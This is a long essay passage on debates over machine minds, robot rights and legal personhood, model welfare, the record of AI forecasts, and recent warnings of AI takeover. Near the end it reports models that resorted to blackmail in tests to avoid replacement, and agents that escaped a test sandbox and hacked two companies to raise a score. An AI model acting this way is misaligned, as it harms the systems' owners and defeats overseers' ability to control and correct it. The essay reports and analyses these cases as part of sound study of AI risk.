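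Some researchers at Yale answered that a computer inside a robot, with a camera and moving limbs, would understand. Searle replied that the man could take the computer's place inside the robot. Some of the symbols would come from the camera, and some of his answers would move the limbs, but he would not know this and would still only be matching shapes. This reply also applies to Brooks's view that intelligence needs a body, if the body only adds more input and output.

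McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats but denied that he had ascribed them to telephones and light switches. He wrote that beliefs should be ascribed only where doing so is the best way to express what someone knows, as when an adult tells a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared such simple cases to 0 and 1, which a good number system includes even though nobody needs one to count that low. He also distinguished the man in the Chinese room from the process the man carries out, and thought the process might understand Chinese even though the man does not.

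McCarthy's rules answer the objection that everything would have a mind, because they exclude stones and penalize every extra belief. They do not show that a thermostat has what a person has when she worries that the room is too cold. Searle did not show that it lacks this, since he wrote that he was asserting the difference between people and thermostats without argument. A machine could satisfy all of McCarthy's rules and feel nothing, which matters for the later dispute about rights because nobody has a duty to be kind to something merely for keeping track of the temperature.

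### Putnam and the civil rights of robots

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, imagined a robot called Oscar with a complete human psychology. Oscar's internal states relate to one another, to what he senses and to what he does exactly as a person's mental states do, although he may be made of switches instead of neurons. Putnam called the question of whether Oscar is conscious the problem of the "civil rights of robots", because he thought robots might one day argue that they were conscious, perhaps sooner than people expected.

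Putnam first rejected several arguments against Oscar. One was that a robot only plays back its programmer's wit, as a gramophone record plays back music. But if Oscar grows up among people, learns from them and then invents a joke, the programmer did not write the joke. Another was that someone could reprogram Oscar. But a sufficiently advanced surgeon could do the same to a person, and that would not show that the person had never been conscious.

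Putnam then imagined that robots like Oscar build robots of their own, which he called ROBOTS. A robot philosopher who knows everything about how a ROBOT is built and how its psychology works still asks whether it is really conscious. Putnam thought the philosopher would be wrong to suppose that some hidden fact remained, because the only open question is whether to accept ROBOTS as members of the community of speakers. He argued that people are in the same position with Oscar, so the question of whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". Until people decide, it is neither true nor false that Oscar is conscious. If people did decide, Putnam preferred that they count Oscar as conscious, since discriminating against hard bodies seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

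Putnam's argument is persuasive about words but much less so about pain. A patient paralysed by a muscle relaxant may wake during surgery, and he feels pain whether or not the surgeons decide to count him as conscious. Putnam could answer that the patient is already one of us and can report the pain afterwards. But if there can be a fact about whether a silent patient is in pain, it is hard to see why there could be no such fact about Oscar. Putnam was also discussing a robot that matches human psychology completely, so his conclusion does not extend to a machine that only talks or looks like a person.

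McCarthy read Putnam, though he drew on other papers, citing Putnam's work of 1961 and 1970. In a letter of April 1979, he told Putnam that he had found much to agree with in that work (McCarthy, 1979). Philosophers and AI researchers were therefore influencing one another directly by the time McCarthy's thermostat example appeared.

### How Kismet made its faces

Putnam's decision became less hypothetical when researchers built robots that people wanted to treat as company. Breazeal (2000), in *Sociable Machines*, a doctoral thesis that Brooks supervised, presents Kismet, the robot head that came out of the work on Cog. It was about one and a half times the size of an adult's head, with large eyes and movable eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears. Breazeal (2003), in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, explains how it produced its expressions:

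1. Kismet has three drives: to be with people, to play with toys and to rest. Each is a number that drifts upwards until the robot gets what satisfies it. Too much of the same thing, such as a face that comes too close, pushes the number too far the other way.
2. The program gives each drive's condition, and each important event, three scores between −1,250 and 1,250. The scores are for arousal, for how pleasant the thing is, and for whether to approach it or withdraw. A toy that moves fast and close to the face scores 1,200 for arousal, −1,000 for pleasantness and −1,000 for approach.
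3. Separate processes for fear, joy, sorrow and other emotions each collect the scores that fit them. The process with the highest activation wins, and its activation fades within seconds.
4. The winner's three scores set the face, by mixing stored positions of the features.

For arousal, the mixture is *a* × (surprised face) + (1 − *a*) × (tired face), where *a* runs from 0 to 1. If *a* is 0.75, arousal moves each feature three quarters of the way from tired to surprised. The program mixes faces similarly for pleasantness and approach and adds the results, with extra positions for strong anger, fear and disgust.

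If nobody comes near Kismet, its drive for company leaves the normal range. Its scores for pleasantness and arousal fall, and it looks bored and then sad. Somebody who sees this may pick up a toy to cheer it up. If she waves the toy too close, fear becomes the dominant emotion, and Kismet's face shows it before the robot acts, because Breazeal set a lower threshold for expressions than for actions. If she continues, Kismet shuts its eyes and turns away.

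Breazeal put "emotion" in quotation marks when she meant only a likeness to the emotions of animals and people. Her claims about Kismet were therefore descriptive, and anyone could check them against the program. But she designed the faces to encourage people to treat Kismet as a socially aware creature.

### What people did

In one test, Breazeal showed 17 people, most of them 12-year-olds, pictures of seven expressions and asked them to choose from ten labels. The share who chose the intended label ranged from 47 per cent for fear to 83 per cent for sorrow, while guessing would give 10 per cent. Seven people who watched videos did somewhat better on average. Both groups were small, and choosing from a list is easier than naming an expression unaided.

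A study of five women is more relevant to the dispute about rights. The researchers asked them to use their own languages to praise, soothe and scold Kismet and to get its attention. Kismet could not understand the words, but it classified the tone of voice and changed its expression to match. When the robot hung its head after a scolding, several of the women looked at the experimenter in distress and said they felt "terrible" or "guilty". They knew it was a machine, and one of them had often worked with it before.

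*Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, by the psychologist Sherry Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues, describes introducing 60 children aged 8 to 13 to the two robots in the summer of 2001 to learn how such objects affect children's ideas about life and friendship. Turkle became worried about what she saw in this field. In the London Review of Books (2006), she described an old woman, estranged from her son, who took comfort from Paro, a robot seal, and felt that it understood her. Turkle wrote that Paro "understood nothing" and worked by pushing "Darwinian" buttons, such as eye contact, which make people respond as if they were in a relationship.

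The experiments show that a face and good timing can make people sympathize with a machine even when they have no false beliefs about it. None of this is evidence that Kismet or Paro felt anything.

### Robots as products and property

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the humanities, brought together researchers and others to discuss robotics. Nobody had asked them for a document, but according to *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016), the academics wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the last day writing five principles.

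The roboticist Winfield, in *The Ethical Roboticist*, reproduces a set of principles for robotics beside a link to a post called "Revising Asimov". Unlike Asimov's laws, which bind robots, these principles bind the people who make and use them. They classify robots as tools and products, make humans the "responsible agents", and require that someone be legally responsible for every robot. The first principle also forbids robots designed mainly to kill, except for national security. The fourth says that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent".

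The fourth principle would stop a company from telling a lonely customer that her robot loves her. It would have done little for the women who scolded Kismet, since they were not deceived. Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, questions whether the principle is correct about robots and people's relationships with them. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, objects that the group started from an inadequate idea of what a human is. *Reflections on the EPSRC principles of robotics from the new far side* finds that the principles suit present robots better than future ones. This criticism matters most for personhood, because "robots are products" describes a vacuum cleaner well but does not settle what Oscar would be.

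The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who helped write the principles, had defended a stronger position that year in a chapter called "Robots Should Be Slaves". She meant that robots should be servants that people own, and she objected to treating any human being that way. She argued that people choose a robot's goals and needs, so they can choose not to build one they would owe anything to. She also argued that people have limited time and sympathy, so giving them to robots leaves less for other people, and that people who blame a robot for an accident are less likely to blame its maker or owner.

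Bryson's argument came directly from her experience in robotics. In the 1990s she worked on Cog at MIT, and visitors told her it would be wrong to unplug it. She would answer that it was not plugged in and did not work. This made her think that a human shape was enough to lead intelligent people into a moral mistake.

### The philosophers' replies

In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza defended rights for some possible AIs. They argued that if one being deserves moral consideration and another does not, there must be a relevant difference between them. An AI could have every morally relevant quality of a human being, such as the ability to suffer and to make plans, and it would then deserve similar consideration, whatever it was made of and whoever made it. They added that its makers would owe it more than they owe a stranger, much as parents owe more to their own children.

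Bryson can accept all of this and still say that nobody should build such a machine. The disagreement is about what to do if somebody builds one anyway, by accident or for profit. Calling it property would not settle how to treat it, since most countries punish farmers for cruelty to cattle they own.

Schwitzgebel and Garza also proposed that designers should give machines an appearance that evokes feelings appropriate to their real moral status. A robot that cannot suffer should not look as if it can, which is close to the British group's fourth principle. The rule also forbids making a machine that can suffer look like an ordinary appliance, because its owner would then mistreat it without noticing.

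David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh think this is the wrong place to start. They argue that nobody can inspect another being's inner life, and that people give moral standing to animals and to one another through the relationships they form. Their view is closer to Putnam's decision, although Putnam required Oscar to share our psychology first. Kismet shows the danger of relying on relationships alone. A company could get moral standing for its products by hiring skilled face designers, while a friendless person, or an ugly animal that nobody keeps as a pet, would have a weaker claim.

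### Electronic persons

The European Parliament treated robot personhood as a question of who pays for damage. On 16 February 2017, members voted 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a resolution on civil law rules for robots. Its introduction mentions Frankenstein's monster and Čapek's robots, and applies Asimov's laws to designers, producers and operators. According to the resolution, the more autonomous robots are, the less people can treat them as simple tools in somebody's hands, and ordinary liability rules may then be insufficient.

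Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several remedies, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. The most famous was a legal status that would, in the long run, make "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" electronic persons, responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament also stated in the resolution that, for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. The proposal did not depend on robots being conscious. Companies are not conscious either, but they are legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and be sued.

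Suppose a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg and a court awards her €50,000. If the robot is the only party liable and its fund holds €20,000, she loses €30,000, and the manufacturer loses nothing beyond what it paid into the fund. Insurance could cover the gap, but it also works when the manufacturer or owner is liable, as it does for cars. Electronic personhood adds something only if nobody else is responsible, which is also when it could most easily shield others from liability. Bryson made this case in 2017 with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant.

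In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics sent the European Commission an open letter opposing legal personhood for robots. The signatories included Noel Sharkey, who had led the campaign against autonomous weapons. They rejected the claim that liability for damage caused by a robot was impossible to prove, and complained that the proposal overvalued even the most advanced robots and reflected science fiction and sensational press reports. They also rejected each legal model for the new status, arguing that robots would acquire human rights, such as dignity and pay, if they were persons as humans are, and would need human beings to represent and direct them if they were persons as companies are.

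Electronic persons are still possible despite this second point. In March 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, and two people act on its behalf. But somebody would also have to act for a robot, and a court could simply hold them responsible. The letter's complaint that robots were overvalued was sound in 2018, but it is weaker now that some systems can work for a day without supervision. As these systems have become more capable, companies have more to gain from a liability shield, so the risk of one has grown.

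The Commission never proposed the new status. In 2019, an expert group it had appointed concluded that legal personality for such systems was unnecessary, and in October 2020 Parliament itself asked for a clear rule that AI systems have none. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the companies that supply and use AI. A new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, extends the manufacturer's liability to software.

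### Cruelty to models

While lawyers were abandoning the idea of electronic persons, some AI researchers had begun to ask whether AI systems could suffer. On 8 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Business Standard reported that the rule, in force since 12 November, covers only extreme cases. Users may still lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status.

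The case for the rule is that it imposes little burden and might prevent serious harm. It gives the models no property, vote or legal standing, so it is much closer to a law against cruelty to animals than to electronic personhood. Another argument does not depend on the models feeling anything. Immanuel Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become hard in their dealings with other people, and the legal scholar Kate Darling has applied this to robots. Nobody has yet settled the psychological question of whether abusing a chatbot has that effect.

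Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects the whole approach. He argued in an August 2025 essay that companies should not build AI that seems conscious, because people would come to believe it is conscious and campaign for its rights. He maintains that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous". He argues that if developers tell models during training that their welfare matters, the models will become very hard to control.

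Developers could test this claim about the effects of training by training two copies of a model, adding documents about its welfare to the training of only one, and comparing how the two respond to an order to shut down. The worry is reasonable, because a system that has learned to value its own continuation has a reason to resist shutdown. But welfare talk cannot be the only cause, because, as Russell pointed out, a machine with any fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies, including Google and OpenAI, sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement.

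Suleyman's objection also applies much more to training than to Anthropic's rule. A company can forbid customers to torment a model without teaching the model anything about its importance, although later models may read about the rule in their training data. Even if he is right about control, that would not show that the models cannot suffer.

Concern for model welfare came mainly from philosophers of mind and people who work on animal welfare. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argued that conscious AI was a realistic possibility in the near future. Kyle Fish, a co-author, became Anthropic's first researcher on model welfare. These researchers were thinking about language models, which have no face or body. Suleyman's warning about AI that seems conscious closely resembles what Bryson and the British group wrote about robots in 2010, but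 his point about control belongs to the debate on AI risk that began with Wiener and Good.

McCarthy and Bryson both advised people not to build machines with a claim to rights. Engineers can follow that advice more easily when they choose a machine's mental qualities one by one, as McCarthy did for his thermostat and Breazeal did for Kismet's three drives. Developers of language models train them on a vast amount of human writing and then have to find out what they have learned. They could therefore build the kind of machine McCarthy and Bryson warned against without deciding to.

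## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below separates documented influence (a citation, a borrowed figure or a person active in both debates) from mere parallels.

| Case | What the machine or calculation did | What people claimed | Who took it up | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter and Wiener | A tortoise with two valves steered towards lights; a checkers program learned to beat its programmer | Walter: perhaps some self-awareness. Wiener: a fast machine may carry out the wrong purpose | Brooks, Russell | Documented |
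| Shakey and *Life* | Planned routes and pushed boxes in tidy rooms | An "electronic person"; machines equal to people within about 15 years | Popular histories, critics of AI forecasts | Documented as an example of hype; a parallel for the arguments about control |
| Serbelloni and Lighthill | Ten men met for five days; 67 researchers answered a poll; one mathematician reviewed the field | The dangers are serious but can wait; robot building has achieved little | British research funders, later surveys of experts | Documented for British funding; mostly a parallel for the surveys |
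| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Followed a paved road at up to 20 km/h | A scout would cross open country at up to 60 km/h | Suchman, Arkin | Documented through their careers; the campaign for a ban began elsewhere |
| Moravec's estimates | Scaled the retina's computing up to a whole brain | A $1,000 computer would match the brain by about 2030 | Bostrom, Cotra | Documented for Bostrom; a parallel for Cotra |
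| Moravec on succession | Compared the costs and growth of human and machine societies | Machines will replace people, who should welcome it | Joy, Vinge, Sutton | Documented |
| Brooks | Genghis walked with 57 small programs and no central model | Intelligence needs a body, so dangerous AI is centuries away | Russell, as an opponent | Documented |
| Robot minds | A thermostat switched the heating; Kismet mixed stored faces | McCarthy: the thermostat has beliefs. Breazeal: people can treat Kismet as socially aware | Searle, Bryson, the European Parliament | Documented for Searle and Bryson; a parallel for Parliament |

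Most of the documented influence came through arguments and people. Bostrom borrowed a number from Moravec, Russell a sentence from Wiener, and Joy several paragraphs from *Robot*. Only Brooks drew on an earlier machine, building his own version of the tortoise robot as a boy.

### From demonstration to forecast

Several of the bold claims developed in the same way. A machine did a narrow task in favourable conditions, and somebody described it with a word for a general human ability, such as "thinks" or "chooses". The forecast then covered whatever a person with that ability could do, and left out the favourable conditions. Darrach went from boxes on a flat floor to months of exploration on the moon. Warwick went from robots with the brain power of a wasp to human-level ones, possibly within ten years. Wiener was more careful, and concluded from the checkers program only that a programmer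 may be unable to foresee what a learning machine will do.

In Darrach's case there may have been no demonstration. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes Bert Raphael, one of Shakey's builders, who said the team was changing computers throughout the visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". Raphael had reason to distance himself from an embarrassing article, but the article supports his account because it describes the new computer, for which SRI had not yet finished the software.

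For Cog and the Autonomous Land Vehicle, by contrast, designers first made a forecast in a proposal and then built a machine that fell short of it.

The same forecast could be both a promise and a warning. The researchers Darrach interviewed expected a machine that could "wipe out war and poverty", and some of them feared losing control of it. Good changed his mind about whether an ultraintelligent machine would save humanity or end it. Joy accepted Moravec's hardware dates but was appalled by the future Moravec welcomed. The promise and the warning both assume a very capable machine, and they differ over who will control it and for what purpose. A missed date therefore counts against both, and the failure of old forecasts is as much a reason to doubt today's sales pitches as today's warnings.

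### Simon's forecasts in context

Herbert Simon's forecasts are standard evidence that AI researchers misjudge their own field. In a 1957 talk, he predicted that computers would win the chess championship within ten years, but it took forty. He also expected them to write music that critics would value and, "in a visible future", to handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

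Muehlhauser looked up the 1960 passage and found that Simon followed the famous sentence with a less well-known prediction that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can do either the bookkeeping of ten people or the digging of one. While machines are scarce, an employer will use them for bookkeeping and leave the digging to people, even though the machines could dig. Simon expected people to keep doing rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment and providing services that depend on meeting customers face to face.

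Muehlhauser's conclusion that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI is too generous, because Simon did say that machines would be technically able to do any work by 1980. But the passage that follows is much more accurate than the sentence usually quoted. In it, Simon noted that machines have trouble with rough surroundings, as robots still do, more than twenty years before anyone named Moravec's paradox.

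To find out whether AI had been prone to repeated hype, Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and traced many published forecasts to their sources. He found over-optimism, which peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1962, for example, I. J. Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, but in 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

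Others were far more cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners for perhaps 15 years before then, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". In Michie's 1972 poll, 42 per cent of respondents expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems for business.

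A fairly small group of AI researchers promised human-level machines in twenty years. They did so for about fifteen years, not throughout the field's history as is commonly said, and many of their colleagues learned from the failure. Muehlhauser is not sure he would have seen through the optimism at the time, but he guesses that Dreyfus would have persuaded him.

### What the collected predictions prove

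The argument from failed forecasts is that experts have predicted human-level AI for decades and been wrong, so the present warnings deserve little belief. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, supplied the argument's best-known statistics. They used a collection of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 predictions to a single year.

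The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Of 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 (34 per cent) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39 per cent). The fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing. They rejected the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

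The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. Good, Moravec and Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Darrach, a journalist, was on the expert side. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and said he was embarrassed, but pointed out that Grace had been able to find it because he and Armstrong had published their data. Brooks had already used the false result in his 2014 essay telling readers to relax.

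AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler fault in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, thirty people make predictions, ten each for 10, 20 and 30 years ahead. By 2012, all 30 ten-year predictions have failed, but only 20 of the 30 twenty-year ones and 10 of the 30 thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions therefore make up half of the failures but only a third of the total. Because short-range predictions fail sooner, the failed predictions should have shorter ranges than the whole set, even if people's forecasting habits never change. If the failed predictions and the whole set have similar ranges, the later forecasters probably behaved differently from the earlier ones.

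AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection, without duplicates or surveys that had counted as single predictions. It has 65 entries and supports some narrower conclusions:

- All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, which was the median for the whole set. The chance of six in a row falling below a median is 1 in 64, so these early forecasters probably were unusually optimistic.
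- Predictions from before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead, which is odd if people were responding to progress. But most of the predictions came within twenty years of one another, so this is weak evidence.
- Surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. Someone with an exciting date is presumably more likely to announce it.
- Since 2000, researchers who work specifically on human-level AI had given a median date of 2033, against 2051 for other AI researchers.

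Recent progress has made 2033 look like a better guess than 2051, so the last two points don't show that enthusiasts are less reliable.

Part of Armstrong and Sotala's argument did not depend on the spreadsheet. People get good at forecasting when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had that experience. They also argued that people predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady work, but not when it needs a new idea. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, because nobody could predict when it would be solved. Moravec's forecasts of computer prices were about steady work and turned out well. His forecasts of intelligence also assumed, without any way of knowing, that no new idea was needed.

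### Wrong about when, wrong about what

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish predicted dates from scenarios, which are claims that if one thing happens, another will follow. The argument from failed forecasts mostly concerns dates. Good's date of 1978 was wrong. His claim that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion was a scenario, and it remained untested in 1978 because no such machine existed. Wiener gave no date for the danger he described, so the passage of time alone cannot refute him.

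The early roboticists also misjudged what the machines would be like. Moravec expected perception and movement to come before reasoning, and Brooks expected a dangerous machine to need skilful hands. McCarthy expected people to understand intelligence before they built it. Such mistakes can be worse for safety than being wrong about when the machines will arrive, because a government that had prepared for Moravec's robots would have inspected factories without checking chatbots.

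A researcher who predicted the wrong dates because they badly misjudged how hard intelligence was to build may also misjudge how an intelligent machine would behave. But the machine could as easily be more dangerous than the researcher thought as less, so the wrong dates make the risk more uncertain without justifying less concern about it.

One should also expect a long record of failed forecasts before any difficult technology arrives. By 1996, Simon's forecast that a computer would win the world chess championship was almost thirty years overdue, and a computer beat the world champion the next year. The record justified doubting people who confidently named a date, but it was not evidence that the event would never happen. By 1996, the strength of the chess programs was a much better guide to what would happen than Simon's old forecast.

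### The objection about present harms

Some critics think the main damage from such claims is already happening. The linguist Emily Bender argues in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026) that "AI" has been a marketing term from the start. In her view, it suggests a single flexible intelligence by lumping together chess programs, protein models and chatbots. Fluent text adds to the illusion because people make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, as Weizenbaum saw with ELIZA. Bender thinks the same illusion now attracts investors, and cites worldwide AI investment of $252.3 billion in 2024.

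The harms Bender describes fall on people with little power. Workers label data for very low pay, and companies and governments use the systems for surveillance. Officials can also use a computer's output to evade responsibility. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would serve as a minister and decide public tenders. Bender writes that if the decisions need judgement, the politicians are avoiding a duty voters gave them. She says little directly about extinction warnings, but she endorses the charge that some people pursuing human-level AI treat present suffering as immaterial compared with an enormous imagined future.

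Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examine the extinction warnings themselves. In September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals and found 81 papers on existential risk from AI. Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people, and a considerable number assumed that it would become conscious or sentient. Probability calculations were common, though often based on little evidence. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, companies and politics on which any future AI depends. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures described in these papers are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, than to plausible dangers that governments should put first. They add that attention is limited, so attention given to one of these futures is taken away from other problems.

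Bareis and colleagues' criticism of the papers about consciousness is fair, but it does not apply to the better arguments, because neither Wiener nor Russell needed a conscious machine. Bareis and colleagues also note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, yet their method excludes all three. Most of the people whose arguments matter here, from Yudkowsky to Cotra, published mainly outside the journals they searched. Bender describes AI as a set of separate, purpose-built systems. That description is out of date, since a single model now writes code, proves theorems and holds conversations, but her account of the labour and the surveillance does not depend on it.

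The early researchers often raised present and distant harms together. Michie's 1971 list of threats began with lost jobs, and the group at Serbelloni worried about tyrants and persuasion as well as loss of control. Weizenbaum, whom Bender quotes, thought judges and psychiatrists should not hand their work to computers. Talk of takeover did not stop these people from seeing nearer problems, but seeing them did not always lead to action. The Serbelloni group listed both kinds of harm and then did almost nothing about either.

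Neither Bender nor Bareis and colleagues measure whether warnings of extinction take money from other problems. Someone could check by comparing grants and laws before and after the warnings became prominent. The answer probably varies. A philanthropist with a fixed budget has to choose between problems, but a law that lets outsiders test a company's models could expose both unfair decisions and a tendency to break into other computers.

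Companies profit when their products seem powerful, and safety organisations raise money when danger seems close. These incentives can explain why somebody makes a claim, and Geraci's comparison with religious apocalypses can explain why people find it attractive, but the claim may still be true. Michie had an obvious interest in defending robot research against Lighthill, yet he was right that it dealt with general questions. A motive matters more when nobody else can examine the evidence, and in 2026 the companies hold much of it.

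### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made chatbots usable, in which people's ratings of answers shape the model's behaviour. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces three lectures he gave in Toronto in November. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but in the lectures he was speaking for himself. He began by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

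Three years is also, uncomfortably, the short end of the range that *Life* attributed to Minsky. Christiano told the audience that he had no quantitative model and no reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to take a frequency, so any number was somebody's subjective opinion. He thought the chance of a takeover would be like a coin flip if developers took the fastest and easiest route, which he hoped they would not. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A steady 4 per cent a year would come to 11.5 per cent after three years, so he evidently expected the danger to grow.

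A probability is harder to refute than the flat predictions of 1957 and 1970. Suppose Christiano puts the chance of a takeover within three years at 15 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 1 per cent. Christiano then gives three years without a takeover a probability of 85 per cent, and the sceptic gives it 99. If no takeover happens, somebody who began evenly divided between them should favour the sceptic by only 54 to 46. Checking the steps that lead to Christiano's conclusion is more useful than waiting, because three years without a takeover would barely settle the argument and a takeover would settle it too late.

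One step is that AI will speed up AI research. Christiano cited a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems had done fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably a year earlier, and around 40 per cent by November. He also said AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks machine learning could see similar gains, although it is "messier" than mathematics and more often delayed by the need for computing power. He put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from a half two months before, and said his data deserved low confidence.

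Another step is that the systems will act against the people running them. In July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The agents fit Samuel's description of a machine that has no will and forms only "subsidiary intentions", since breaking into Hugging Face was a step towards a good score. The harm to the companies did not depend on whether the agents had minds, which is what Bender disputes.

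The evidence is thinnest for the last step, that such systems would win. In BetaKit's October interview, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano said that incidents of this kind had so far done "very small-scale harms". Wiblin says in his introduction to the lectures that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. These are large differences, and Christiano, like Good, has to rely on judgement where the evidence is missing.

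Even so, Christiano's warning has far better support than the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s. Simon and Minsky extrapolated from a handful of small programs to machines that nobody knew how to build. Christiano is talking about systems that already exist and have already misbehaved, and people test their abilities every month. Forecasters now also get some of the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing, at least on predictions about the next few months.

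The old evidence was easier to check, because SRI published reports so detailed that a reader can still see what Shakey's programs did with a blocked door. Christiano complained that companies keep the most important information to themselves. According to Infobae, he said that three researchers from the evaluation group METR spent weeks at Anthropic studying private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results. Outsiders have to take their word for it, and the critics' suspicion of motives is most reasonable here.

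### Postponing the decision or the preparation

In 1972 the men at Serbelloni agreed that machine intelligence needed more time to develop before anyone acted on its dangers. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324.

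The letter's signatories warn that AI research may soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They put off the decision to slow down, as the Serbelloni group had put off acting, but they want the preparation to start now. This makes their position much closer to that of Minsky and Papert, who wanted the problem of control solved before society came to depend on the machines. Starting now also avoids the weakness in McCarthy's case for waiting, which left no time to prepare.

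The letter cites competition as the reason no company can slow down alone. A laboratory that slows down while its rival carries on loses the lead, and one that carries on while its rival slows down can take it. Each therefore carries on, even if both would prefer that everyone slow down. The Serbelloni group had also feared such competition, but in 1972 there was no product to compete over.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the letter and defends its mild wording as necessary to get so many signatures. He also quotes an early count, based on staff listed on LinkedIn, in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what most employees think, although it is good evidence that many senior people are worried. The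 signatories also have less to gain from alarm than Michie's colleagues had from reassurance, since a slowdown could cost their employers money, though it might benefit a company that is already ahead.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it at once. The comparison is fair about the size of the risk, but a city can close its own bridge, while a country that stops developing AI does not stop others from continuing. The letter asks governments to work on this problem but does not say who would order a slowdown or what evidence would justify one.

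The employees had asked the government to act in their July letter. In September the lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI answered with a letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), that urged the laboratories to work together. They called coordinated pacing "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". The companies may not be free to coordinate by themselves. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, pointed out that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems, because the law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.
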